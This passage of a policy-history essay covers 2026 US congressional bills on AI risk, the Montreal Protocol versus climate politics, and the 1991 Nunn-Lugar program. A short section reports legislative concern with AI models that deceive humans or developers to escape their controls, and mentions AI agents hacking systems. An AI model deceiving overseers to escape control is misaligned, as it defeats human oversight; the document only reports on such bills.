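On the same day, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced another bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown. That would conflict with the FRONTIER Act, whose emergency section lets only the commerce secretary issue emergency orders over imminent catastrophic risk unless another law expressly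 refers to that section. Redrafting could easily fix the conflict, but it shows how little the supporters of AI safety laws had settled about who should be in charge.

### The warnings of September

The largest burst of activity in Congress came about seven weeks after the break-in. In early September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also went public with their fears. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader, might introduce a bipartisan bill as early as the following week. People close to the talks said that Coxon's resignation was the main motive for the bill, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks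 fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026).

If they were right, the event that moved the Senate was a warning, not an attack. But Congress is normally away for much of August, so the delay doesn't prove that the break-in had no effect. Other senators linked their proposals directly to the break-in. Missouri Republican Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI's part in the incident and called the company's conduct "reckless." He and Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal also wrote to congressional leaders, asking for a vote on a bill they had introduced a year earlier that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems for dangers, including loss of human control. They wrote that recent hacking by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the threat (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

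Hawley and Blumenthal were acting as policy entrepreneurs in Kingdon's sense. Aides told Roll Call that the Thune-Klobuchar bill also built on earlier legislation, which the two senators had got through committee in the previous Congress.

Some of the industry was asking for a law. On September 9 OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company wanted mandatory national safety requirements, and its lobbyists emailed congressional offices the same day. Lehane asked for "meaningful action over policy perfection." In the DNA case, support from the companies that would have to obey the rule helped make it respectable among Republicans. The AI companies' support did not have that effect in September, and President Trump treated it as a reason for suspicion.

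Asking for regulation in general terms also commits a company to very little, and the details were harder to agree on. Disagreements with Anthropic at one stage put the Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar agreement on hold, according to Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service relaying a Punchbowl News report.

On September 11, a day after reporting momentum in the senators' talks, Gold (2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go (*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). Negotiators were considering a "duty of care," a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the plan would let the commerce secretary ask a developer to prove that it was meeting the duty. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft would let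 the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

By the end of September, members of Congress could choose among at least five approaches, with four different departments in charge.

| Proposal | Main backers | Main remedy | Department in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Published safety plans, outside audits, incident reports, emergency orders | Commerce |
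| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Developers must be able to shut systems down | Homeland Security |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Federal testing of advanced AI | Energy |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Duty to take reasonable precautions | Commerce |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced AI | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |

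Trahan had political reasons for choosing Commerce. At an event in Washington on September 15, she said that her bill would put AI safety where the public could see it, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus." Trump's June order had assigned the National Security Agency to choose models for early examination. The sponsors would not have needed to make this argument if AI risk had already belonged to one policy subsystem.

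### What stood in the way

On September 14 Trump wrote on social media that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX." He grouped it with the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Most of the recent warnings had come from people who worked in AI, but the post gave Republican voters a clear party cue to see them as another attack on the president. In another post he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

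House Speaker Mike Johnson of Louisiana was milder but reached the same conclusion. He said the companies could regulate themselves and slow down if they wished, and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. He also signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before leaving for a six-week recess that would run past the election.

Senate talks continued at first despite Trump's position. The day after his "hoax" post, Thune told reporters he was still working with Klobuchar on what he thought was the "right approach," though he wondered whether the bill would get "any traction." Thom Tillis, the only senator who had voted to keep the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, rejected the word "hoax." He wanted the industry to design its own rules first, and Congress to write some of them into law later. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican,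 blamed the short calendar and other priorities. Republicans could stop the bill without voting against it, and they had little reason to say publicly that the president was the obstacle, so their silence on that point is weak evidence that he didn't matter.

The other part of the dispute was preemption, or whether the federal law would override state laws. Cantwell, the top Democrat on Cruz's committee, was outside the negotiations. She opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak, and she also wanted independent testing. Many Republicans wanted preemption because it would make regulation lighter, while Democrats would accept it only in exchange for strict rules. Any change that made the bill easier for one group to support therefore made it harder for the other. Not every Republican favored preemption, and DeSantis and Bannon had fought it the year before.

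States acted before Congress did. Newsom signed two more AI safety laws around the start of September. One requires a California agency to designate independent organizations by 2028 to assess the risks of new advanced models, and the other sets up a registry of AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act would displace state law on outside auditing, among other subjects. Each new state law gives companies another reason to want a single national standard, but also adds to what Democrats would lose by accepting one.

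The sharpest disagreement over remedies came with a bill that Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, released on September 23. It would ban "superintelligence," meaning AI that exceeds human thinking across many fields or could destroy humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before building a model and get approval before releasing it.

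According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also prohibit early signs of superintelligence, including the ability to deceive humans. The FRONTIER Act would instead require a developer to report a model that deceived it in order to escape its controls. Members of Congress who share the same fear could still disagree about whether to ban such a model or require its developer to report it.

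Sanders argued that letting the companies build more advanced products was irresponsible if their leaders admitted they were losing control. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safety rules, credited both men with taking the danger seriously but preferred "a more measured approach."

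The ban itself probably didn't block the Senate bill. Sanders and Casar had no Republican partner, and Klobuchar and Cruz were already disagreeing about a much weaker measure. But Sanders had announced his plan early in the month, and a proposed pause made it easier for Johnson to treat every call for safety rules as a call for a moratorium, even though the testing bills did not include one.

On September 29 Everett and Gold reported that the Cruz-Klobuchar talks had stalled and that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame duck, the session between the election and the start of the new Congress in January, and added, "I'm frustrated by that."

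The problem stream had moved furthest of Kingdon's three streams since July. Members of both parties now described AI agents as a present danger, although the president and the speaker rejected the most serious warnings. The policy stream was ready in the House, where the FRONTIER Act had a complete text, but unfinished in the Senate. The politics stream was not ready in either chamber. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the speaker decides what reaches the House floor.

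### A voluntary accord

Also on September 29, Trump announced an agreement of his own. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments on AI. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Arnold & Porter, a law firm, explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that Trump told federal agencies to use the term in an order signed the same day. He had complained at the United Nations a week earlier that "artificial" made the technology sound fake.)

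The White House announced the first deadlines on December 3. Reuters reported that day, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due a month later.

Trump had thus accepted outside auditing, which is also a central part of the FRONTIER Act, less than three months after calling the danger a hoax. The remaining disagreement was over whether it should be mandatory. The accord is voluntary, while the bill would require the largest developers to use federally licensed assessors, and a company that broke the rules could pay up to $1 million a day.

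The history of DNA screening suggests that the accord could either delay legislation or help it. The voluntary guidance of 2010 lasted 13 years, partly because officials could point to it when asked what they were doing. But suppliers' voluntary checks also created procedures and experienced screeners that federal rules later drew on. AI auditing is new enough that a year of practice might make a later law easier to write. The accord's effect on Congress could also depend on whether the public can see what the companies do. In September more than two dozen advocacy groups from the left and right were still asking the administration to publish the details of an earlier voluntary framework for testing AI models.

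### The midterms and the new Congress

Democrats won control of both chambers in the November 3 election, starting in January 2027. The result is poor evidence of a mandate to regulate AI, because polls taken that autumn put the issue well behind the economy, although Sanders told CNN that it had become a major campaign issue across the country.

Even so, control of Congress determines who can hold hearings and which bills come up. Since before the election, House Democrats had been planning a select committee on AI with the power to subpoena witnesses. Bill Foster of Illinois and Lieu led the effort, and Lieu wanted both parties to take part. Democrats on the committees that already oversee parts of AI were the most likely opponents, because they would have to share their authority. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed a joint committee of both chambers modeled on the one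 Congress created in 1946 to oversee atomic energy. Either committee would give AI risk a permanent place in Congress. Peters and Hogwood's history of federal organizations suggests that such a place can matter long after the original alarm has passed.

Lieu's partner Moran joined the Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia to start the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. According to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), it would be the first congressional caucus devoted to the safety and security risks of advanced AI. Caucuses can't approve bills, but they can help members agree on a text before a committee takes it up. Whitesides said Washington too often presented a "false choice" between doing nothing and banning AI.

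Some Democrats were moving toward stronger measures. Sanders declared a national emergency over AI and repeated his call for a pause and a ban, and Newsweek reported that Slotkin was also calling for a pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would accept a pause if it was verifiable and worldwide, including China, but thought such a pause unlikely. In the meantime, he wanted strong regulation in democracies and tighter limits on AI chip sales. Democrats, who had needed the Republican majority leader's cooperation in September, would soon set the Senate's agenda, but they disagreed about what it should include.

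### Whether the window closed

The argument that the window for legislation closed rests on timing and politics. Everett and Gold thought it was nearly shut by mid-September, and the committee did not vote before the election. Any 2026 bill that hasn't passed by January will lapse. The accord gives members who would rather not vote a reason to wait. Trump remains president until January 2029, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who was leaving the House, expected little from Congress because AI companies fund politicians and help write the rules. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote. He thought only a president and cabinet could change this.

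One argument on the other side is that attention had not faded by December. Under Downs's cycle, interest should have dropped once people saw what a remedy would cost, yet members of Congress formed a new caucus and proposed new committees after the election. Amodei expected the next few months to be "an intense time for AI legislation." A change of government can also create an opportunity for legislation, and January will bring new majorities. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told Newsweek she saw support in both parties for requiring testing and safety incident reports, both of which are already in the FRONTIER Act.

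Five months is also a short time to judge a focusing event. The Oil Pollution Act became law about 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill. It had also been stuck for years over whether federal rules should replace state ones, and Congress passed it without displacing state oil-spill liability laws. That history is a reason to wait before judging, but Congress then had a president, George H. W. Bush, who was willing to sign an oil-spill bill.

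The distinction between agenda windows and decision windows resolves part of the disagreement. The break-in and the September warnings kept AI risk on Congress's agenda through the end of the year, and Republicans and Democrats wrote or revived bills together, but no decision window opened in 2026. The new majorities can bring a bill to a vote in 2027, but they will depend on Republicans to reach the Senate's 60-vote threshold and on Trump to sign the bill. His only concession by December was a voluntary one.

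## Ozone depletion, and why climate change went the other way

Ozone depletion is the example people most often give of American politicians agreeing about a slow, global and highly technical danger. In 1988 the Senate approved a treaty on it with no votes against, and Ronald Reagan, a Republican who distrusted regulation, signed it. Climate change reached Congress at about the same time but became one of the most partisan subjects in American politics. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein noted that the two problems are alike enough for many Americans to confuse them. In both, long-lived gases from many countries build up in the atmosphere, and no country can solve the problem alone. The parties must have split over climate change because of something the two problems don't share.

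### How CFCs destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Manufacturers first used them in refrigerators because the alternatives could catch fire or poison people, and later in air conditioners and, above all, aerosol spray cans. CFCs hardly react with anything, which makes them safe to use at home but also means that nothing in the lower atmosphere removes them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that, over many years, CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to break them apart and release their chlorine.

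A free chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂). When the chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms pair up and the chlorine is free again (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). One chlorine atom can therefore destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it in a less reactive compound.

The ozone layer absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. By a 1971 estimate, losing 1 percent of it would cause 7,000 more cases a year. Some CFCs last a century or more, so the damage would continue long after people stopped releasing them.

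### The ban on spray cans

The United States used nearly half the world's CFCs in the mid-1970s, and the theory that they deplete ozone got heavy press coverage there. Americans cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half before any federal rule existed. Sunstein argues that they did so because they could easily picture skin cancer and because giving up spray cans was no hardship.

Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 to let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) act, without waiting for proof, against any substance it could "reasonably" expect to damage the ozone layer. In 1978 the agency banned CFCs as propellants in all but essential sprays, and American production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95 percent.

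CFC producers disputed the science at first. A senior executive at DuPont, the world's largest, told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative." Producers also ran a publicity campaign against the theory and argued that waiting a few more years for research would do no harm.

The ban covered only the easy part of the problem, and support for going further weakened. Little happened in the first two years of the Reagan administration. In 1982 American delegates to international talks said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. The government changed course again in 1983 and asked other countries to ban CFC spray cans, which would impose no new costs on Americans. European governments refused. Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest producers, strongly influenced Britain's position. In 1985 American negotiators also raised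 a worst-case scenario, a sudden collapse of ozone concentrations, and European officials accused them of "scare-mongering."

### The hole and the fight in Washington

In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 percent since 1957. By 1987 the "hole" was as large as the United States. Scientists had not predicted it and at first could not explain it.

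DuPont and the industry's lobbying group said in September 1986 that they would accept international limits on CFCs. When the treaty talks became serious that December, the American negotiators asked for an immediate freeze, then cuts, and finally the near-elimination of the chemicals.

Other officials then tried to weaken that position. The Office of Management and Budget doubted that steep cuts were worth the cost, and some officials agreed with the industry that a freeze was enough. The GPO index to the *Congressional Record* lists articles that members entered in May 1987, including "Regrettable Retreat on Ozone Front" and one about pressure from companies that used CFCs. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel reportedly suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, which did not help his side. In June the Senate voted 80 to 2 to urge Reagan to keep to the original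 American position.

A study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers settled the argument by finding that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls, by either the industry's cost estimate or the EPA's. Reagan sided with the EPA, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later called the study "a major break."

Delegates from more than 60 countries met in Montreal that September. The Europeans wanted a freeze and the Americans a 95 percent cut, and they settled on a 50 percent cut by 1998. Developing countries got ten extra years, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol on March 14, 1988, by 83 to 0, with 17 senators not voting, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467*. In his signing statement of April 5, published by the Reagan Library (1988),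 Reagan cited the unanimous vote as proof of the country's willingness to act.

### What the hole, the substitutes and the cost estimates contributed

The order of events limits how much the ozone hole, the discovery of substitutes or Reagan's cost-benefit analysis can explain the treaty, though popular accounts often give one of them as *the* reason for it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their theory |
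| March 1978 | The EPA bans CFCs in most spray cans |
| 1983 | The United States proposes an international ban on CFC spray cans |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic hole |
| September 1986 | DuPont accepts international limits |
| December 1986 | American negotiators ask for near-elimination of CFCs |
| June 1987 | The Senate votes 80–2 for that position |
| Mid-1987 | The Council of Economic Advisers finishes its study, and Reagan backs steep cuts |
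| September 16, 1987 | Countries sign the Montreal Protocol |
| March 14, 1988 | The Senate approves it, 83–0 |
| March 15, 1988 | A NASA-led panel blames CFCs for the ozone loss |
| March 24, 1988 | DuPont says it will stop making CFCs |
| June 1990 | Countries agree in London to end CFC production by 2000 |

The ozone hole was discovered too late to explain the American ban on CFC spray cans or the proposal of 1983. It made the danger vivid during the treaty talks, and according to one history that Sunstein quotes, it "dramatically transformed the politics." But nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused it. The negotiators worked from models of gradual worldwide loss, and the 50 percent figure came from those models and from bargaining with Europe.

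Proof that CFCs caused the ozone hole mattered more for what happened after Montreal, when it helped turn a 50 percent cut into a phase-out. In August and September 1987, scientists flew aircraft into the hole and found high levels of chlorine monoxide where ozone was missing. Icy clouds that form in the Antarctic winter convert harmless chlorine compounds into reactive ones, and the spring sunlight then sets off rapid destruction of ozone. The NASA-led Ozone Trends Panel blamed CFCs in its report of March 15, 1988. The Senate had voted for the 50 percent cut a day earlier, without the strongest evidence. Early that month, DuPont's chairman had told three senators that the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts. Nine days after the report, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

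Substitutes were not ready in 1986 either, and DuPont thought they were still years away. Sunstein attributes the company's shift that year partly to progress on safe alternatives, but it had largely stopped looking for them around 1981, when new regulation seemed unlikely. Substitutes would also cost more than CFCs, so customers would buy them only if a rule removed the cheaper product. This gave DuPont a commercial reason to want a rule, much as the large DNA suppliers have now. CFCs weren't especially profitable, American producers expected to do well in the market for replacements, and DuPont warned that production would move abroad unless a treaty covered as many countries as possible. The industry was confident in 1986 that it could invent a substitute, and a treaty made the research worth paying for.

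The cost estimates came last. By mid-1987 the American negotiators had already taken an aggressive position and the Senate had endorsed it, so the Council's study kept the administration from retreating. Sunstein also reports figures that the EPA produced for the treaty at about that time, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | Montreal Protocol | The same cuts by the United States alone |
|---|---|---|
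| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

Almost all the benefits came from protecting American lives and health. The EPA expected more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165 without controls and about 200,000 with a 50 percent cut. It may have overstated the benefits, because projections that long are uncertain, the analysts gave future lives nearly as much weight as present ones, and the agency wanted the treaty. But even if it had overstated them fiftyfold, the benefits would still have been more than three times the costs.

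The last column matters for the comparison with climate change because it shows that the United States would at first have gained even if every other country had done nothing. Senators who distrusted foreign governments could therefore still vote for the treaty. The benefits of acting alone would not have lasted, however. The EPA expected the world to lose half its ozone by 2100 without controls and 49 percent if only the United States acted.

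### How climate change lost its early agreement

The politics of climate change began in much the same way. While campaigning for president in 1988, George H. W. Bush promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect." In 1992 the United States became the first industrialized country to ratify the United Nations climate convention, though it had insisted on leaving out binding limits on emissions.

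On July 25, 1997, before the Kyoto conference that was to set limits on greenhouse gas emissions, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican. It opposed any treaty that bound rich countries without also setting limits for developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate.

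The Byrd-Hagel vote was as bipartisan as the vote on the ozone treaty, but the senators agreed on what they would refuse. The resolution only set conditions for a treaty, and some senators who wanted one supported it, so the vote wasn't against all climate policy.

In 1997, Gallup found nearly equal shares of Republicans and Democrats saying that the effects of global warming had already begun. The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap tracked answers to that question and others across ten Gallup polls in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views of Global Warming* (2011). In 2001, 60 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans thought the effects had begun. By 2010 the figures were 70 and 29 percent, so the gap had grown from 11 points to 41. Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats. Concern rose with education among Democrats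 but not among Republicans, as one would expect if the people who follow politics most closely were learning their party's position.

The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula concluded that Republican voters were partly reacting against Democrats on climate change, not simply following their own party. *Party Cues in the News* (2021) combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate skepticism from 1986 to 2014 and used software to track politicians' messages about climate change in the news. Skepticism moved with party leaders' messages, and Democratic leaders' messages mattered most, including for Republicans. In an experiment with 3,000 Americans, statements by Democrats could also push Republicans toward skepticism.

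The evidence over time doesn't rule out a third cause that moved both the news and opinion, and the participants in the experiment were paid online volunteers who don't represent the country. But the timing supports these findings. Al Gore, a former Democratic vice president, released the film *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006 and became the best-known advocate of climate action. The Republican presidential nominee in 2008, John McCain, favored limits on emissions, yet Republican voters were becoming more skeptical.

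### A climate rule inside the ozone treaty

The later history of refrigerants offers a test, because the ozone treaty also became a climate treaty. Manufacturers replaced many CFC refrigerants with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and don't destroy ozone. But HFCs are greenhouse gases, some of them thousands of times as strong as carbon dioxide, ton for ton. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase them down.

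A group of Republicans asked President Trump to send the Kigali Amendment to the Senate, but he never did, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate ratifies treaty to curb emissions of greenhouse gas refrigerants* (2022). Congress acted without the treaty in December 2020, when it passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act as part of a large spending bill. Trump signed the act, which directs the EPA to cut the supply of HFCs by 85 percent over 15 years.

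President Biden submitted the amendment in 2021. National Law Review's *U.S. Senate Approves Kigali Amendments Governing HFC Emissions* (2022) explains that approval would have little direct legal effect in the United States. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce still asked senators to vote yes and warned that it might count the vote in its ratings of them, according to Inside Climate News' *Senate Votes to Ratify the Kigali Amendment*. The industry had estimated that the amendment would add 33,000 manufacturing jobs by 2027.

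Even so, more than half of Senate Republicans opposed moving to a final vote on the Kigali Amendment, according to *Kigali climate treaty clears Senate hurdle* (Dillon, 2022). The Senate approved it by 69 to 27 on September 21, 2022 (Senate Democrats, *Roll call vote*, 2022). Republicans cast all 27 no votes and 21 of the yes votes. A treaty that cost almost nothing at home and had the support of the affected industry therefore won only 44 percent of the Republicans who voted. Just before the vote, senators adopted without opposition an amendment declaring that the treaty should not treat China as a developing country (Congressional Record, 2022). They still had the concern behind the Byrd-Hagel resolution, but this time they attached it to a treaty they approved.

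By 2026 the parties and the industry were in court over how quickly to carry out the policy. At the White House on May 21, Trump announced looser refrigerant rules with supermarket executives beside him, and the EPA published them five days later. A refrigerant's global warming potential measures how much heat a ton of it traps compared with a ton of carbon dioxide. Biden's rules would have required refrigerants in new supermarket systems to stay below 150 or 300, depending on the system's size and type. The new limit is 1,400 until 2032, when the old limits return, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Finalizes Targeted Relief from HFC Technology Transitions Rule* (2026). The law firm had represented chip manufacturers who won a delay in the same rule.

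Trump said he was helping business, but many American manufacturers objected (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda*). Two trade groups, the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy and the Air-Conditioning, Heating, and Refrigeration Institute, sued in June because their members had already spent heavily to comply with the earlier rules, and later asked for a quick ruling (Cheuk, 2026, *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback*). The Alliance began in 1980 as the CFC industry's lobby against further controls.

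Three groups of distributors and contractors also sued. PHCC (2026), one of the three, said in their joint announcement that the rule would raise demand for HFCs while the AIM Act keeps cutting the supply. Eighteen Democratic attorneys general filed their own case (Law360, *18 State AGs Sue EPA Over Hydrofluorocarbons Rollback*), as did the environmental group NRDC (2026). Alta Refrigeration, a Georgia manufacturer, sued because the EPA had not loosened the rules enough (McKenna, 2026, *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*).

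Trump's rule didn't change the act's schedule for cutting supply. In June the Supreme Court let stand a ruling that upheld the EPA's use of the act (Kurt (2026), *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*). The United States also remained in the Kigali Amendment, although Trump had ordered the country out of the Paris climate agreement on his first day back in office. Kaur, Doniger and colleagues (2026), in *10 Years After Kigali*, counted the United States among the amendment's 174 members in October, and two more countries had joined by mid-November (allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026)). The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year.

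### Testing the explanations

Sunstein's main explanation is cost. Prominent analyses at the time found that the Kyoto Protocol would cost the United States far more than it gained, possibly even if every member complied. That explains the 95–0 vote well. But Republicans and Democrats had the same estimates in 1997 and drew the same conclusion, so cost can't explain why they moved apart afterwards. The price of solar and wind power also fell steeply in the 2010s, and the parties still didn't come back together.

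The figures are open to dispute. The environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw, replying to Sunstein, denied that cost-benefit analysis can meaningfully be applied to climate change (Magraw (2008)). According to Physics Today's *Does Reagan's cost–benefit thinking on ozone show the way on climate?* (2012), Sunstein argued that year that the benefits of a sensible climate agreement would far exceed its costs, and that Reagan had disregarded conservative ridicule of the ozone scientists.

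Magraw put more weight on the number of activities involved. A few chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, so a government could regulate them without dealing with every refrigerator owner. Carbon dioxide comes from most of the world's power plants, vehicles, furnaces and steel mills. Two Senate votes in 2022 help to show how much this mattered. In August the Senate passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate spending law in American history, by 51 to 50 with no Republican votes. Six weeks later, 21 of the Republicans who had opposed it voted for the Kigali Amendment.

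The comparison is imperfect, because the August law also covered taxes and drug prices, and Democrats used a procedure that didn't require Republican votes. Still, a chokepoint and a willing industry probably won over many Republicans. The same two advantages were enough for a unanimous vote in 1988, so something else must have led 27 senators to vote against the treaty. It may have been the association with climate change, or the general decline of cooperation in the Senate.

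The effect on daily life explains less of the partisan divide over climate change than it seems to. People gave up CFC spray cans easily, while climate policy affects driving, heating and the price of electricity. But later ozone rules covered refrigerators and car air conditioners, which Americans valued highly, and few people complained because manufacturers changed the refrigerant and kept the machines. The burden on consumers depended mostly on whether a good substitute existed. Higher fuel prices would also affect voters of both parties, although rural drivers, who lean Republican, would feel them more.

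Ozone controls and climate limits both had organized opponents, including some of the same people. In *Doomsday Déjà vu*, a paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, Ben Lieberman presented the ozone treaty as a warning against Kyoto and denied that the ozone treaty had achieved its goals at minimal cost. But critics of ozone controls lost their most important potential ally when DuPont decided to sell replacements for CFCs. Oil and coal companies had no comparable product to sell, and they had far more to lose. Opposition followed industrial interests abroad too. Britain resisted ozone controls while its largest chemical company did, and it later supported climate limits more readily than the United States.

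Organized opposition may also have helped divide the parties. In 2008 Americans for Prosperity, a group founded by the brothers Charles and David Koch, whose company refines oil, began asking politicians to sign a pledge against climate taxes. In 2010 Representative Bob Inglis, a South Carolina Republican who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his party's primary. Inglis had other disagreements with conservative voters, but his colleagues could see the risk of supporting such a tax. Such groups were active while the gap in the polls was widening, so it's hard to separate their influence from the reaction against Democrats that Merkley and Stecula found.

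Party leaders best explain the *timing*. Senate Democrats already wanted strict ozone controls in 1987, so Reagan's support could bring in Republicans without losing Democratic votes. The presidents who pushed hardest on climate change were Democrats, whose party was already more eager to act, and their support gave Republicans a reason to object. This matches Lee's finding that presidential involvement tends to divide senators, though the effect depends on the president's party.

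Ozone policy did eventually draw partisan attacks. In the 1992 campaign Bush mocked Gore as "Ozone Man," although that same year his own administration had moved up the deadline for ending CFC production. In 1995 Representative Tom DeLay of Texas, a leader of the new Republican majority in the House, sponsored a bill to repeal the ban on CFCs, and Arizona's legislature passed a law claiming the right to make them. Neither effort changed anything. The treaty and the federal law were already in force, and the companies that might have backed DeLay were selling the substitutes. When Republican leaders turned against climate policy, it had no comparable law or industry behind it.

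## Securing Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War

Three years after it approved the ozone treaty, the Senate agreed to spend American defense money on destroying Soviet nuclear weapons. Voters in a recession had little patience for helping an old enemy, and in mid-November 1991 the first version of the plan met so much opposition that its sponsors withdrew it. Twelve days later the Senate passed a smaller version by 86 to 8. The program that followed, usually called Nunn-Lugar after the Georgia Democrat Sam Nunn and the Indiana Republican Richard Lugar, operated in Russia for about two decades. The sponsors' decision to call the money defense instead of aid is the usual explanation for the reversal, but it accounts for only part of it.

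### The autumn of 1991

In August 1991, Communist hard-liners tried to overthrow Soviet president Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup collapsed within three days, but it left the central government too weak to hold together a country with about 30,000 nuclear weapons. Les Aspin, the Democratic chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, proposed moving $1 billion from the defense budget into food and medicine for the Soviet Union. He argued that chaos in a nuclear-armed country was now a bigger threat than a deliberate attack, and he called the aid "defense by different means," according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Defense Funds Asked for Soviets*. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney said the transfer would break a budget agreement. Senate Republican leader Bob Dole called it a "raid" on the defense budget.

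The number of weapons awaiting destruction then grew quickly. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw many of its own nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev answered with rapid cuts, as the History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016) recounts. These promises and a treaty the two countries had just signed committed the Soviet Union to destroying roughly 15,000 weapons. Soviet officials said they lacked the money and equipment to do it quickly, and asked for American help.

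In the first week of November, Aspin and Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, put a $1 billion plan into the annual defense bill while negotiators were reconciling the House and Senate versions. It would have paid for food, medicine, dismantling weapons and converting arms factories. That same week Harris Wofford, a Democrat, won a Senate seat in Pennsylvania in an upset after campaigning on domestic problems. Conservative Republicans attacked the Soviet plan first, and many Democrats didn't want to defend it because their leaders were accusing Bush of neglecting Americans. The White House had "no objection" but would not ask for it. Nunn withdrew the plan on November 13, complaining that colleagues had told him they agreed with it but their constituents wanted help for Americans first (Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon's Bill*).

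On November 21 Nunn and Lugar invited a group of senators to breakfast to hear about the danger, and by Lugar's count sixteen came. The same day, Harvard researchers released a study of what could happen to the weapons as the Soviet Union broke up. The Los Angeles Times' *Funds Sought to Control Soviet 'Loose Nukes'* reported their warning that there was "no option to wait." Ashton Carter, one of the researchers, said that without help the Soviets could dismantle only 2,000 weapons a year and would need seven years to finish. After the breakfast, the senators wanted up to $500 million to deal with the weapons alone, and called it a matter of national security, not foreign aid.

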